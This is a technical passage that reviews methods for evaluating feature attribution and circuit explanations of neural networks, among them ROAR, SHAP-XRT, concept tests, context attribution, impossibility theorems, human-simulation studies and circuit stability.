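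For any one image, gradient times input attributes the whole output to the pixel with the spot, which is a good local explanation. Averaging the sizes of these scores over many images gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the five positions. These averages only show where the spot tends to be. A photographer who aimed slightly to the left would get different averages from the same network. The color of the spot determines the outcome, but color isn't one of the five variables.

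Refitting gives the same five numbers. Without the middle pixel, a new network still predicts perfectly unless the spot was in the middle. In that case all the remaining pixels are gray, so the best prediction is 0 and the squared loss is 1. This happens 40% of the time, so the average loss rises by 0.4. The problem is therefore the choice of variables, not the attribution method.

Some researchers do average relevance scores by position. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) studies networks that recognize emotions from electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers averaged the relevance maps within each group of participants, autistic or typically developing, and removed inputs in the order of the averages. Averaging by position is easier to defend here than for photographs, provided that each position stands for the same electrode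 and the same moment in every recording.

### Redundant pixels

Real objects cover many pixels, which creates a second problem. Suppose the outcome follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and each of 100 pixels equals the outcome plus its own independent noise with variance 1. With $n$ pixels, the lowest possible squared loss is $1/(1+n)$. This loss is 0.0099 with all 100 pixels, 0.0100 with 99, 0.091 with ten and 1 with none.

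Removing any one pixel and refitting therefore raises the loss by only 0.0001, far less than the usual difference between two training runs. The 100 separate increases add up to about 0.01, although the pixels together reduce the loss by 0.99.

Photographs are similarly redundant. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average color. Networks trained on the altered images labeled 63.53% of them correctly, compared with 76.68% for the intact images. Without retraining, the same replacement cut the original network's accuracy to 0.5%. The usual perturbation test, which doesn't retrain the network, may therefore mostly measure the errors a network makes on images unlike those it was trained on.

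### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this procedure into a benchmark for attribution methods, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a network, and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of each image with the average color. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
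4. Repeat this with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

If a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked positions should make accuracy fall quickly. ROAR is the closest counterpart to refitting for images, but it removes different positions from each image, so it can account for an object appearing in different places. However, it scores an attribution method rather than measuring the importance of any variable.

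The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, on three collections of photographs and at every level of removal. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of each image didn't fix this. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead of their average, did far better than random. Squaring the scores without averaging did slightly better than random.

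A ranking can get a bad grade even if it correctly describes the original network. Suppose every photograph of a horse has a watermark, and the network recognizes horses by the watermark alone. A correct attribution method ranks the watermark first. A new network trained without the watermark learns to recognize the horse itself, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad grade. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) reasonably concludes that ROAR is more a test of finding the key features of a data set than of explaining one network.

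The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a horse, a gray silhouette remains, and a new network can learn to recognize it. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a variant called ROAD to reduce it.

Neither version removes an advantage for blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing the maps from its own method brought their ROAR results level with those of two slightly better methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this more widely. Blurring a finished map uses no information about the network, so it can't make the map more informative about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Two random ways of removing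 pixels from photographs of birds suggest why:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbors, but it can't reconstruct a whole rectangle. ROAR therefore correctly measures a greater loss of information when the rectangle is removed, even though neither set of pixels was chosen using the network. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning variants tended to remove whole objects, so part of that lead may come from the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR usable, but recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the results.

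### Grouping pixels

The simplest way to handle redundant pixels is to remove them in groups. In the example with 100 noisy pixels, removing them all at once raises the loss from 0.01 to 1. Grouping also makes Shapley values feasible to compute, since 20 segments have only about a million subsets.

A segmentation program usually chooses the groups of pixels based on colors and edges. This assumes that the network uses each segment as a unit. If a boundary cuts a dog in two, either half may be enough to recognize it, so removing one half at a time has almost no effect. Segments also don't have a fixed meaning, because segment 12 may be a dog in one image and a fence in the next. To compare images, someone has to label the segments, and the variable is then "dog" rather than a set of pixels.

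### Testing one region of one image

A test for a single image avoids having to match variables between images. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, adapt the conditional randomization test to ask whether region $j$ affects the network's output when a set $C$ of other regions is already known:

1. Keep $C$ and $j$ as they are, draw the rest of the image from its distribution given those parts, and record the output.
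2. Do the same $K$ times while keeping only $C$.
3. Count the outputs from step 2 that are at least as high as the one from step 1, add 1, and divide by $K + 1$. This is the p-value.

The null hypothesis is that adding region $j$ doesn't change the distribution of the network's output. It concerns the network's response to one image, not the outcome in a population.

The average difference between the outputs of steps 1 and 2, $\gamma$, is one of the terms that the Shapley value with conditional filling averages. For outputs between 0 and 1 and a large $K$, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value satisfies

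$$E[p] \le 1 - \gamma, \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[p] \ge \gamma^2 \ \text{ if } \gamma < 0$$

A term above 0.95 therefore guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05, and a term below −0.22 rules that out. A term between these values could go with an expected p-value on either side of 0.05. For example, if adding a region always raises the output from 0.50 to 0.51, the term is only 0.01. But no output from step 2 reaches 0.51, so with $K = 99$ the p-value is 0.01. If the outputs varied widely around the same two averages, the term would still be 0.01, but the p-value would typically be near 0.5.

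For the whole Shapley value $\phi$, the corresponding upper limit on the expected p-value is $2(1 - \phi)$. In the paper's example, a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Even the largest gives a limit of 1.3, which rules nothing out because a p-value can't exceed 1. The theorem is most useful as a warning against reading ordinary Shapley values as evidence of statistical significance.

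The test detects only regions that raise the output. The paper wrongly infers from a strongly negative Shapley value that an input "does not contribute", when such an input lowers the output a great deal. Running the test on $1 - f$ would detect it. The p-value also depends on how many random completions the analyst averages each output over. More completions leave less variation, so with enough of them any positive effect, however small, gets the lowest possible p-value.

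The analyst chooses the region and the set $C$, assuming that a program can draw realistic completions of the image. For large images, this requires a generative model.

### Concepts in place of pixels

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) lets the user name the variables in words, such as "stripes". A vision-language model, which represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, measures how much of each concept an image contains. "Stripes" means the same thing wherever the stripes are in the image, so population measures become usable again. The paper tests whether the network's output depends on a concept at all, whether it still does given the other listed concepts, and whether a concept matters in one particular image.

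Each test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis as new data arrive. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, so the test rejects it at the 5% level once the gambler has 20 dollars. The test usually rejects sooner for concepts with stronger effects, so the order of rejection gives a ranking of the concepts.

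In one experiment, a network counted colored digits placed at random in a 4 × 4 grid, with over 99% accuracy. The number of red threes depended on the other digits. With two orange threes, a second green five raised the chance of an extra red three from 10% to 90%, but green fives made no difference when there were no orange threes. The single-image test found the same pattern in the predicted number of red threes, while Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions, marked only the red threes.

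Teneggi and Sulam conclude that pixel maps can mislead, because a user would never learn from them that the prediction depends on green fives. But when the test draws new images with a given number of green fives, the number of red threes changes too, so a network that used only red threes would produce the same result. The test is right about what the network's output is associated with, which may differ from what the network uses, so Grad-CAM may well be right about the latter.

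For each of ten kinds of animal, they also ranked 20 concepts, half of which applied to the animal. On average, 65% of the top ten concepts from the marginal test applied, compared with 57% for the conditional test and 53% for a linear model built on the concepts. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the last two were barely better than chance. The low scores are partly due to the measure, since a network needn't use every concept that applies to an animal.

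When the user chooses the concepts, we have to assume that the vector for a phrase captures what the user means by it and that the list is complete enough. If a network recognizes camels by the sand and "sand" isn't on the list, the method may attribute the prediction to a correlated concept instead.

### A ground truth for concepts

Older concept methods often check whether a simple model can predict a concept from a layer's activations. The prediction can succeed merely because the concept correlates with something the network uses. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, instead calculate what share of the variance of a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. When concepts overlap, the method assigns the variance they share to the strongest one. If a layer contained only $X_0$, and $X_1$ had a correlation of 0.6 with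 it, the method would assign 100% of the variance to $X_0$ and none to $X_1$, although $X_1$ alone explains 36%.

The ground truth for testing ICON came from a simulator that draws images from known causes. The simulator made it possible to change one concept, keep the network's weights fixed and measure how much of each layer's variance followed the change. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, so their true importance was zero. Across 90 networks, ICON's typical errors in the last two hidden layers were 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, the drop in $R^2$ from leaving out a concept did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

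The simulation does not test the hard case of correlated concepts, because the concepts that really affected the images were independent of one another. Suppose a layer contains $X_0 + X_1$, and the two have a correlation of 0.99. ICON's rule would give 99.5% to whichever happened to look slightly stronger in the sample and 0.5% to the other. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this allocation is a convention for reducing false positives.

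The evidence from real images is still encouraging. One test used a skin-cancer network trained on images without a certain microscope artifact, and test images in which the artifact was correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% importance in the last two layers, while the prediction-based method gave it up to 12%. In a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, ICON identified sex as the main concept. After the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

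The auditor chooses the concepts and needs a few hundred images labeled for them. ICON assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. It reports the share of variance that no concept explains, but a large share could mean either a missing concept or a nonlinear encoding.

In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) test whether two groups of images, such as healthy and diseased retinas, have different average activations in a trained network, then use gradients to trace the difference back to regions of each image. The variables come from the network's training rather than from a list of concepts, so the method assumes that the network's activations capture the differences that matter. The p-value applies only to the difference between the groups, so the method gives no error rate for a highlighted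 region.

### Regions between one case and the population

Even a variable with a fixed meaning can matter in some cases and not in others. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model that computes $X_1 + X_2$ when $X_6$ is negative and $X_3 + X_4$ when it is positive, with independent inputs between −1 and 1. If $X_6$ is 0.5 and $X_1$ is 0.8, changing $X_1$ has no effect on the output. But the Shapley value of $X_1$ is still 0.2, because it averages over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. In half of those orders $X_1$ is revealed before $X_6$, which raises the expected output by 0.4.

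R-LOCO calculates how much the loss for each case rises when each variable is left out of the model. It then groups cases with similar lists of increases and averages within each group. For this model, 97% of the variables it ranked highest were the ones in use, compared with 41% for Shapley values and 50% for ordinary refitting. In a model with interactions, the figure for R-LOCO fell to 67%. It can also miss regions. If the output is $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ otherwise, the loss increases for both variables are the same on either side, so the method can't tell the two regions apart.

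The analyst still chooses the variables, but a clustering algorithm chooses the regions. This assumes that effects roughly add up within each region. The method doesn't work for individual pixels, because the increase in loss from each one is too small to use for clustering. It could work for concepts, for example if a network uses stripes to recognize zebras but not horses.

### Parts of a language model's context

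Context attribution aims to identify which parts of the documents in a prompt led to a language model's answer. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah, Georgiev and Madry, 2024) removes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model is to give the same answer. It then fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score, much as in Kernel SHAP.

Two papers from 2025 reduce the computing needed to find which parts of a text affect a model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, uses the model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing text. Averaging the weights is unreliable, so the method uses examples of real removals to learn how much each attention head should count. Its scores are about as good as those from many removals and take much less computing. *TracLLM*, by Wang, Zou, Geng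 and Jia, searches long contexts by scoring large blocks of text, keeping the highest-scoring ones and dividing them further.

Redundancy is as much of a problem in text as in images. If two sentences say that a meeting is in March, removing either one may not change the model's answer, even though the answer depends on them. Removing whole blocks of text reveals this dependence only if both sentences are in the same block.

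A program usually chooses the variables by splitting the text into sentences or passages. Measuring a variable's importance by removing it assumes that the model reads the shortened text normally. But if we remove "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", nothing identifies the "She" in the next sentence, "She won two Nobel Prizes". The sentence about Warsaw can then get credit for an answer about the prizes.

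The scores also apply only to one answer to one prompt. The seventh sentence of the next prompt is about something else, so averaging scores by sentence number would show only where useful sentences tend to be, as with the white and black spots. Studying prompts in general requires a variable that is defined for every prompt, such as whether the documents contradict one another.

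## Whether attributions say why the network gave its output

If attribution scores explain why a network gave an output, someone who has them should be able to predict its output for a somewhat different input, as argued earlier. Researchers have tested this with a theorem and with experiments on people.

### A theorem about complete methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer about a model from the scores for one input. The user picks one variable and a range around its current value, then uses only the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the output in that range, such as that it rises with the variable or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. Each is calculated for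 whichever model makes that probability lowest.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. One who always chooses the second hypothesis has 0 and 1. Any form of guessing gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that for every method that is complete and linear,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with marginal filling are both complete and linear, so no method of inferring the model's behaviour from their scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem requires that some of the baseline lie outside the chosen range, and that the possible models include functions that behave in either way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

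Three functions of a single input show how the proof works. The input is 3 and the baseline is 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score | Output at 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| $1.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

When a model has only one input, a complete method must assign that input the whole difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, which is 3 in every row. But near 3, the first model rises, the second is flat and the third falls. In general, we can choose any behavior near the input, then change the function further away until the average output over the baseline gives the score we want. With more inputs, the proof uses functions that depend only on the chosen variable, and by linearity that variable's score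 is the same as in the one-input case.

The gradient does distinguish the three models, whose slopes at 3 are 1, 0 and −1. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient always shows whether the output responds to small enough changes. As printed, their proposition uses one range for all models. That can't be right, because a model can be flat at 3 and become steep at 3.01, so the range has to depend on the model. If the user chooses the range in advance, the gradient has no worst-case guarantee either.

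### How far the theorem reaches

Later work has sometimes misdescribed this result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents it as a purely negative theorem about complex functions with many linear pieces. But the functions in the table need at most one bend between 0 and 3, and the original paper also proves that a different approach works.

A better objection is that the theorem concerns worst cases. One pair of models is enough to make the guarantee no better than guessing, even if training would never produce either of them. Statisticians similarly require a significance test to control false positives for every distribution that fits the null hypothesis. But someone checking one trained network mostly cares about the kinds of network that training produces.

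Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this with a result about averages. Take the models $ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The slope is $2a - 1$, while any complete method gives a score of $0.25a - 1$. The two have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. (The general version guarantees an error rate of at least a quarter, but its proof needs a baseline with mean zero, which the statement leaves out.)

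They also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted if raising the variable gave higher outputs than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

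The results on tables are more damaging than those on images, because the variables in the images were individual pixels, and few people read a heatmap to learn the effect of a single pixel.

The theorem also covers only changes near the actual input. A score of 3 in the table above still correctly gives how much the output would fall if the input went back to the baseline. A user who knows more about the model can sometimes do better. For example, a user who knows that the toy network $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ has no biases can recover its slopes at (3, 1) by dividing the Integrated Gradients scores for a zero baseline by the inputs. Doing the same with the Shapley values of 4 and 3 gives 1.33 and 3 instead of the correct 1 and 4.

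### Asking the network directly

A user who can run the network doesn't need scores to answer questions like these. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$, or doesn't change at all. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying $n$ random values in the range. If the user answers "yes" whenever an output changes, there are no false alarms. The output can't change at only one isolated point if its slope is never steeper than $L$, because it then has to differ from its original value for a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ on both sides of the largest change. If both stretches lie inside the range, the chance of detecting the change is at least

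$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a change of 0.01 in a range of 0.05, with $L = 1$, one run of the network has a 40% chance of detecting the change and five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together. For ten variables, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting such a change with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs.

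This is the best method for a user with one precise question, such as whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. But like a lookup table, it shows what the network does without explaining why.

### People who try to predict a model

The theorem assumes the user sees the scores for a single input. In practice, people often see many explained predictions and can look for a pattern, so they might do better than the theorem suggests.

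The early evidence was mixed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe one study in which heatmaps didn't help people predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about images, and another in which heatmaps helped only slightly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables and found clear benefits in very few cases, including LIME on tables. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

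Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied images together with the network's labels and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then had to predict the network's labels for new images without any heatmap. These are the accuracies in the last of three sessions:

| Task | No heatmap | Uninformative heatmap | Six attribution methods |
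| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9–84.1% |
| Types of leaf | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5–86.3% |
| Photographs, half of them mislabeled by the network | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1–62.6% |

In the first task, the network was using the background, such as snow or grass, so a heatmap that highlights the snow makes the rule almost obvious. In the third task, where people needed to understand the network's mistakes, no method clearly helped. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that heatmaps fail in such cases because they show where the network's evidence is but not what it is. When two classes look alike, people need to know what to look for. A method's results on the usual tests of faithfulness didn't predict whether it would help people.

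Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate a heatmap needs to be. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had labeled A or B. Each line contained an added peak (A) or valley (B) at a random place, hidden among natural peaks and valleys of similar size, and a heatmap highlighted the place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more labels without feedback. There was no real network or attribution method, which allowed the researchers to shift the heatmap by exact amounts:

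| Overlap with the true place | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap, and nobody in the last two groups got more than 75% right. Even with a perfect heatmap, many people stayed close to 50%. Making a very inaccurate method more faithful may therefore help users, while a small improvement to a good method could make no difference.

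In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested more directly whether people can reason about changed inputs. They gave 340 people linear weights, a decision tree or both, as approximations of a network that classified wines or mushrooms. Participants predicted the network's output and also chose one attribute to change so that the output would switch, which they did less well. Weights helped most for wine, where the relationships were fairly linear, and the tree helped most for mushrooms. Because these explanations described the whole model, the results aren't evidence about scores for a single case, but they do show that people can find it hard to choose a change that would switch the output even when they have a general rule.

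Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations of language models, using a second language model in place of human participants. The second model saw a passage, a question and the first model's answer, and had to predict the first model's answer to another question about the passage. Across three models and 1,204 pairs of questions, naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential word changed it by between −1 and +1 point. Showing the first model's own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

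Much of that last gain isn't specific to the model. When Hong and Roth used the reasoning of one model, Llama, to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18 points on average, compared with 24 points for Llama's own answers. The reasoning mostly helped with understanding the passage, which makes any competent model easier to predict. A prediction test therefore needs a control like this one before a good result counts as evidence about why a particular model gave its answer.

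### Finding faults

People also use attributions to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation, including attribution, on networks trained to rely on known artifacts. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know which artifact to look for, especially when it was something like a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a network relied on an artifact when it didn't.

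Some causes of a network's mistakes can't appear in a heatmap of its input. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to use a red patch as a shortcut for telling sheep from cows, and then mistook a sheep for a cow in a picture with no patch. A heatmap of that picture can't highlight the patch because it isn't there. The researchers found the problem by tracing the prediction back to the pixels of influential training images.

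### Circuits as explanations

A mechanistic explanation seems better suited to explaining why a network gave its output, because it describes the steps between input and output. The explanation is usually a circuit, which *Unboxing the Black Box* defines as the smallest part of a network's graph of connections that carries out a given task. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) frame the claim that a circuit explains a particular behavior as a hypothesis that the behavior is due to a small subset of the network's attention heads and MLP blocks.

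Researchers test such a claim by patching. The behavior survives when they patch everything outside a sufficient circuit, and disappears when they patch a necessary one. In the toy network, the hidden unit $h_1$ is a sufficient circuit for inputs such as (1, 1), where $h_2$ is off. At (3, 1), the network gives 8 instead of 7 when $h_2$ is set to zero. Researchers therefore need to specify the inputs for which a circuit is supposed to hold.

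The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in roughly three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a last group of heads away from "John".
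3. The last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", into the prediction.

The model still strongly preferred "Mary" when the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with averages. Testing necessity was harder because other heads took over some of the copying when the main copying heads were switched off.

An attribution could show that the three names matter. The circuit also lets us predict what the model will do with other sentences. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer should switch to "John". If it becomes "Susan", no name is repeated, and the model should no longer clearly prefer either of the first two names. Knowing the circuit is therefore much closer to knowing why the model gave its answer, at least for sentences of this form. But none of the prediction studies above gave people a circuit, so they provide no evidence about whether circuits help people more than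 scores do.

### Different circuits for the same behavior

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. Suppose two hidden units are both 1 for some inputs and both 0 for the rest, and the network outputs "yes" when their sum is above 0.5. If we set either unit to zero, the other still produces the same output for every input. The two units therefore form separate circuits that no test of sufficiency can distinguish.

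Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary in practice. They calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, the fast approximation, it was often larger than the average.

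For a given input and a given replacement, each connection has a single exact effect, so this variation isn't a defect in an explanation of one output. It becomes a problem when researchers average the effects over many inputs and present the highest-scoring connections as the circuit for a whole task.

Méloux and colleagues tested how stable such circuits are by repeating the search with different data, on three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in either. They measured a circuit's error as the share of inputs for which it and the full model give different answers.

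| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples resampled from the same data | 0.56 | 44% |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 connections each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 14 connections. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because it leaves out one task, matching verbs to their subjects.

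The settings of the search can matter even more. In one task, the model had to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. On a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their errors were almost the same, 19% and 20%, so a researcher could not use the error to choose between them.

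Other results in the paper are less informative about good circuits. For the task with the two names, every circuit found in the same Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Those circuits had at most 12 connections and don't explain the behavior, so it isn't surprising that they differ from one another. Méloux and colleagues also note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally right, since some of the instability could come from small samples or poor approximations. The circuits could also share a stable core despite the measured instability, because the measure gives minor connections as much weight as major ones.

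They recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the overlap, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the replacement values, because changing them changes what is being measured, as changing the baseline does for attributions.

### Statistics for circuits

In these proposals, prompts take the place of patients, and components take the place of variables. Maleki and colleagues argue that statisticians could contribute more, since researchers have no agreed way to judge whether a circuit is complete, minimal or applicable to new cases. One of their suggestions is a measure of the variance that a circuit explains, like $R^2$ in regression. They don't give a formula, but a natural one is

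$$R^2_C = 1 - \frac{E[(f(X) - f_C(X))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(X))}$$

where $f_C$ is the network's output when we patch everything outside the circuit $C$. For a population of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the toy network gives 7 and 4, with a variance of 2.25. The circuit $h_1$, with $h_2$ set to zero, gives 8 and 4. The average squared error is 0.5, so the circuit explains 78% of the variance. If we instead set $h_2$ to its average of 0.5, the outputs are 7.5 and 3.5, and the share rises to 89%. Anyone who reports this measure would have to report the replacement as well.

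A circuit that explains a high share of the variance also may not be the only one that does. In the example with two identical units, each explains 100% of the variance, and removing either one loses nothing. A similar problem arises with near-copies among ordinary variables.

Maleki and colleagues also recommend correcting for multiple tests. Screening thousands of neurons produces chance findings, as screening thousands of genes does, and controlling the false discovery rate would limit them. But if the null hypothesis is that a neuron has no effect, a test with enough prompts would select nearly every neuron, because almost all neurons in a trained network have some tiny effect on the output. Researchers would need to test instead whether a neuron's effect is larger than some minimum, chosen according to what the circuit is supposed to explain.
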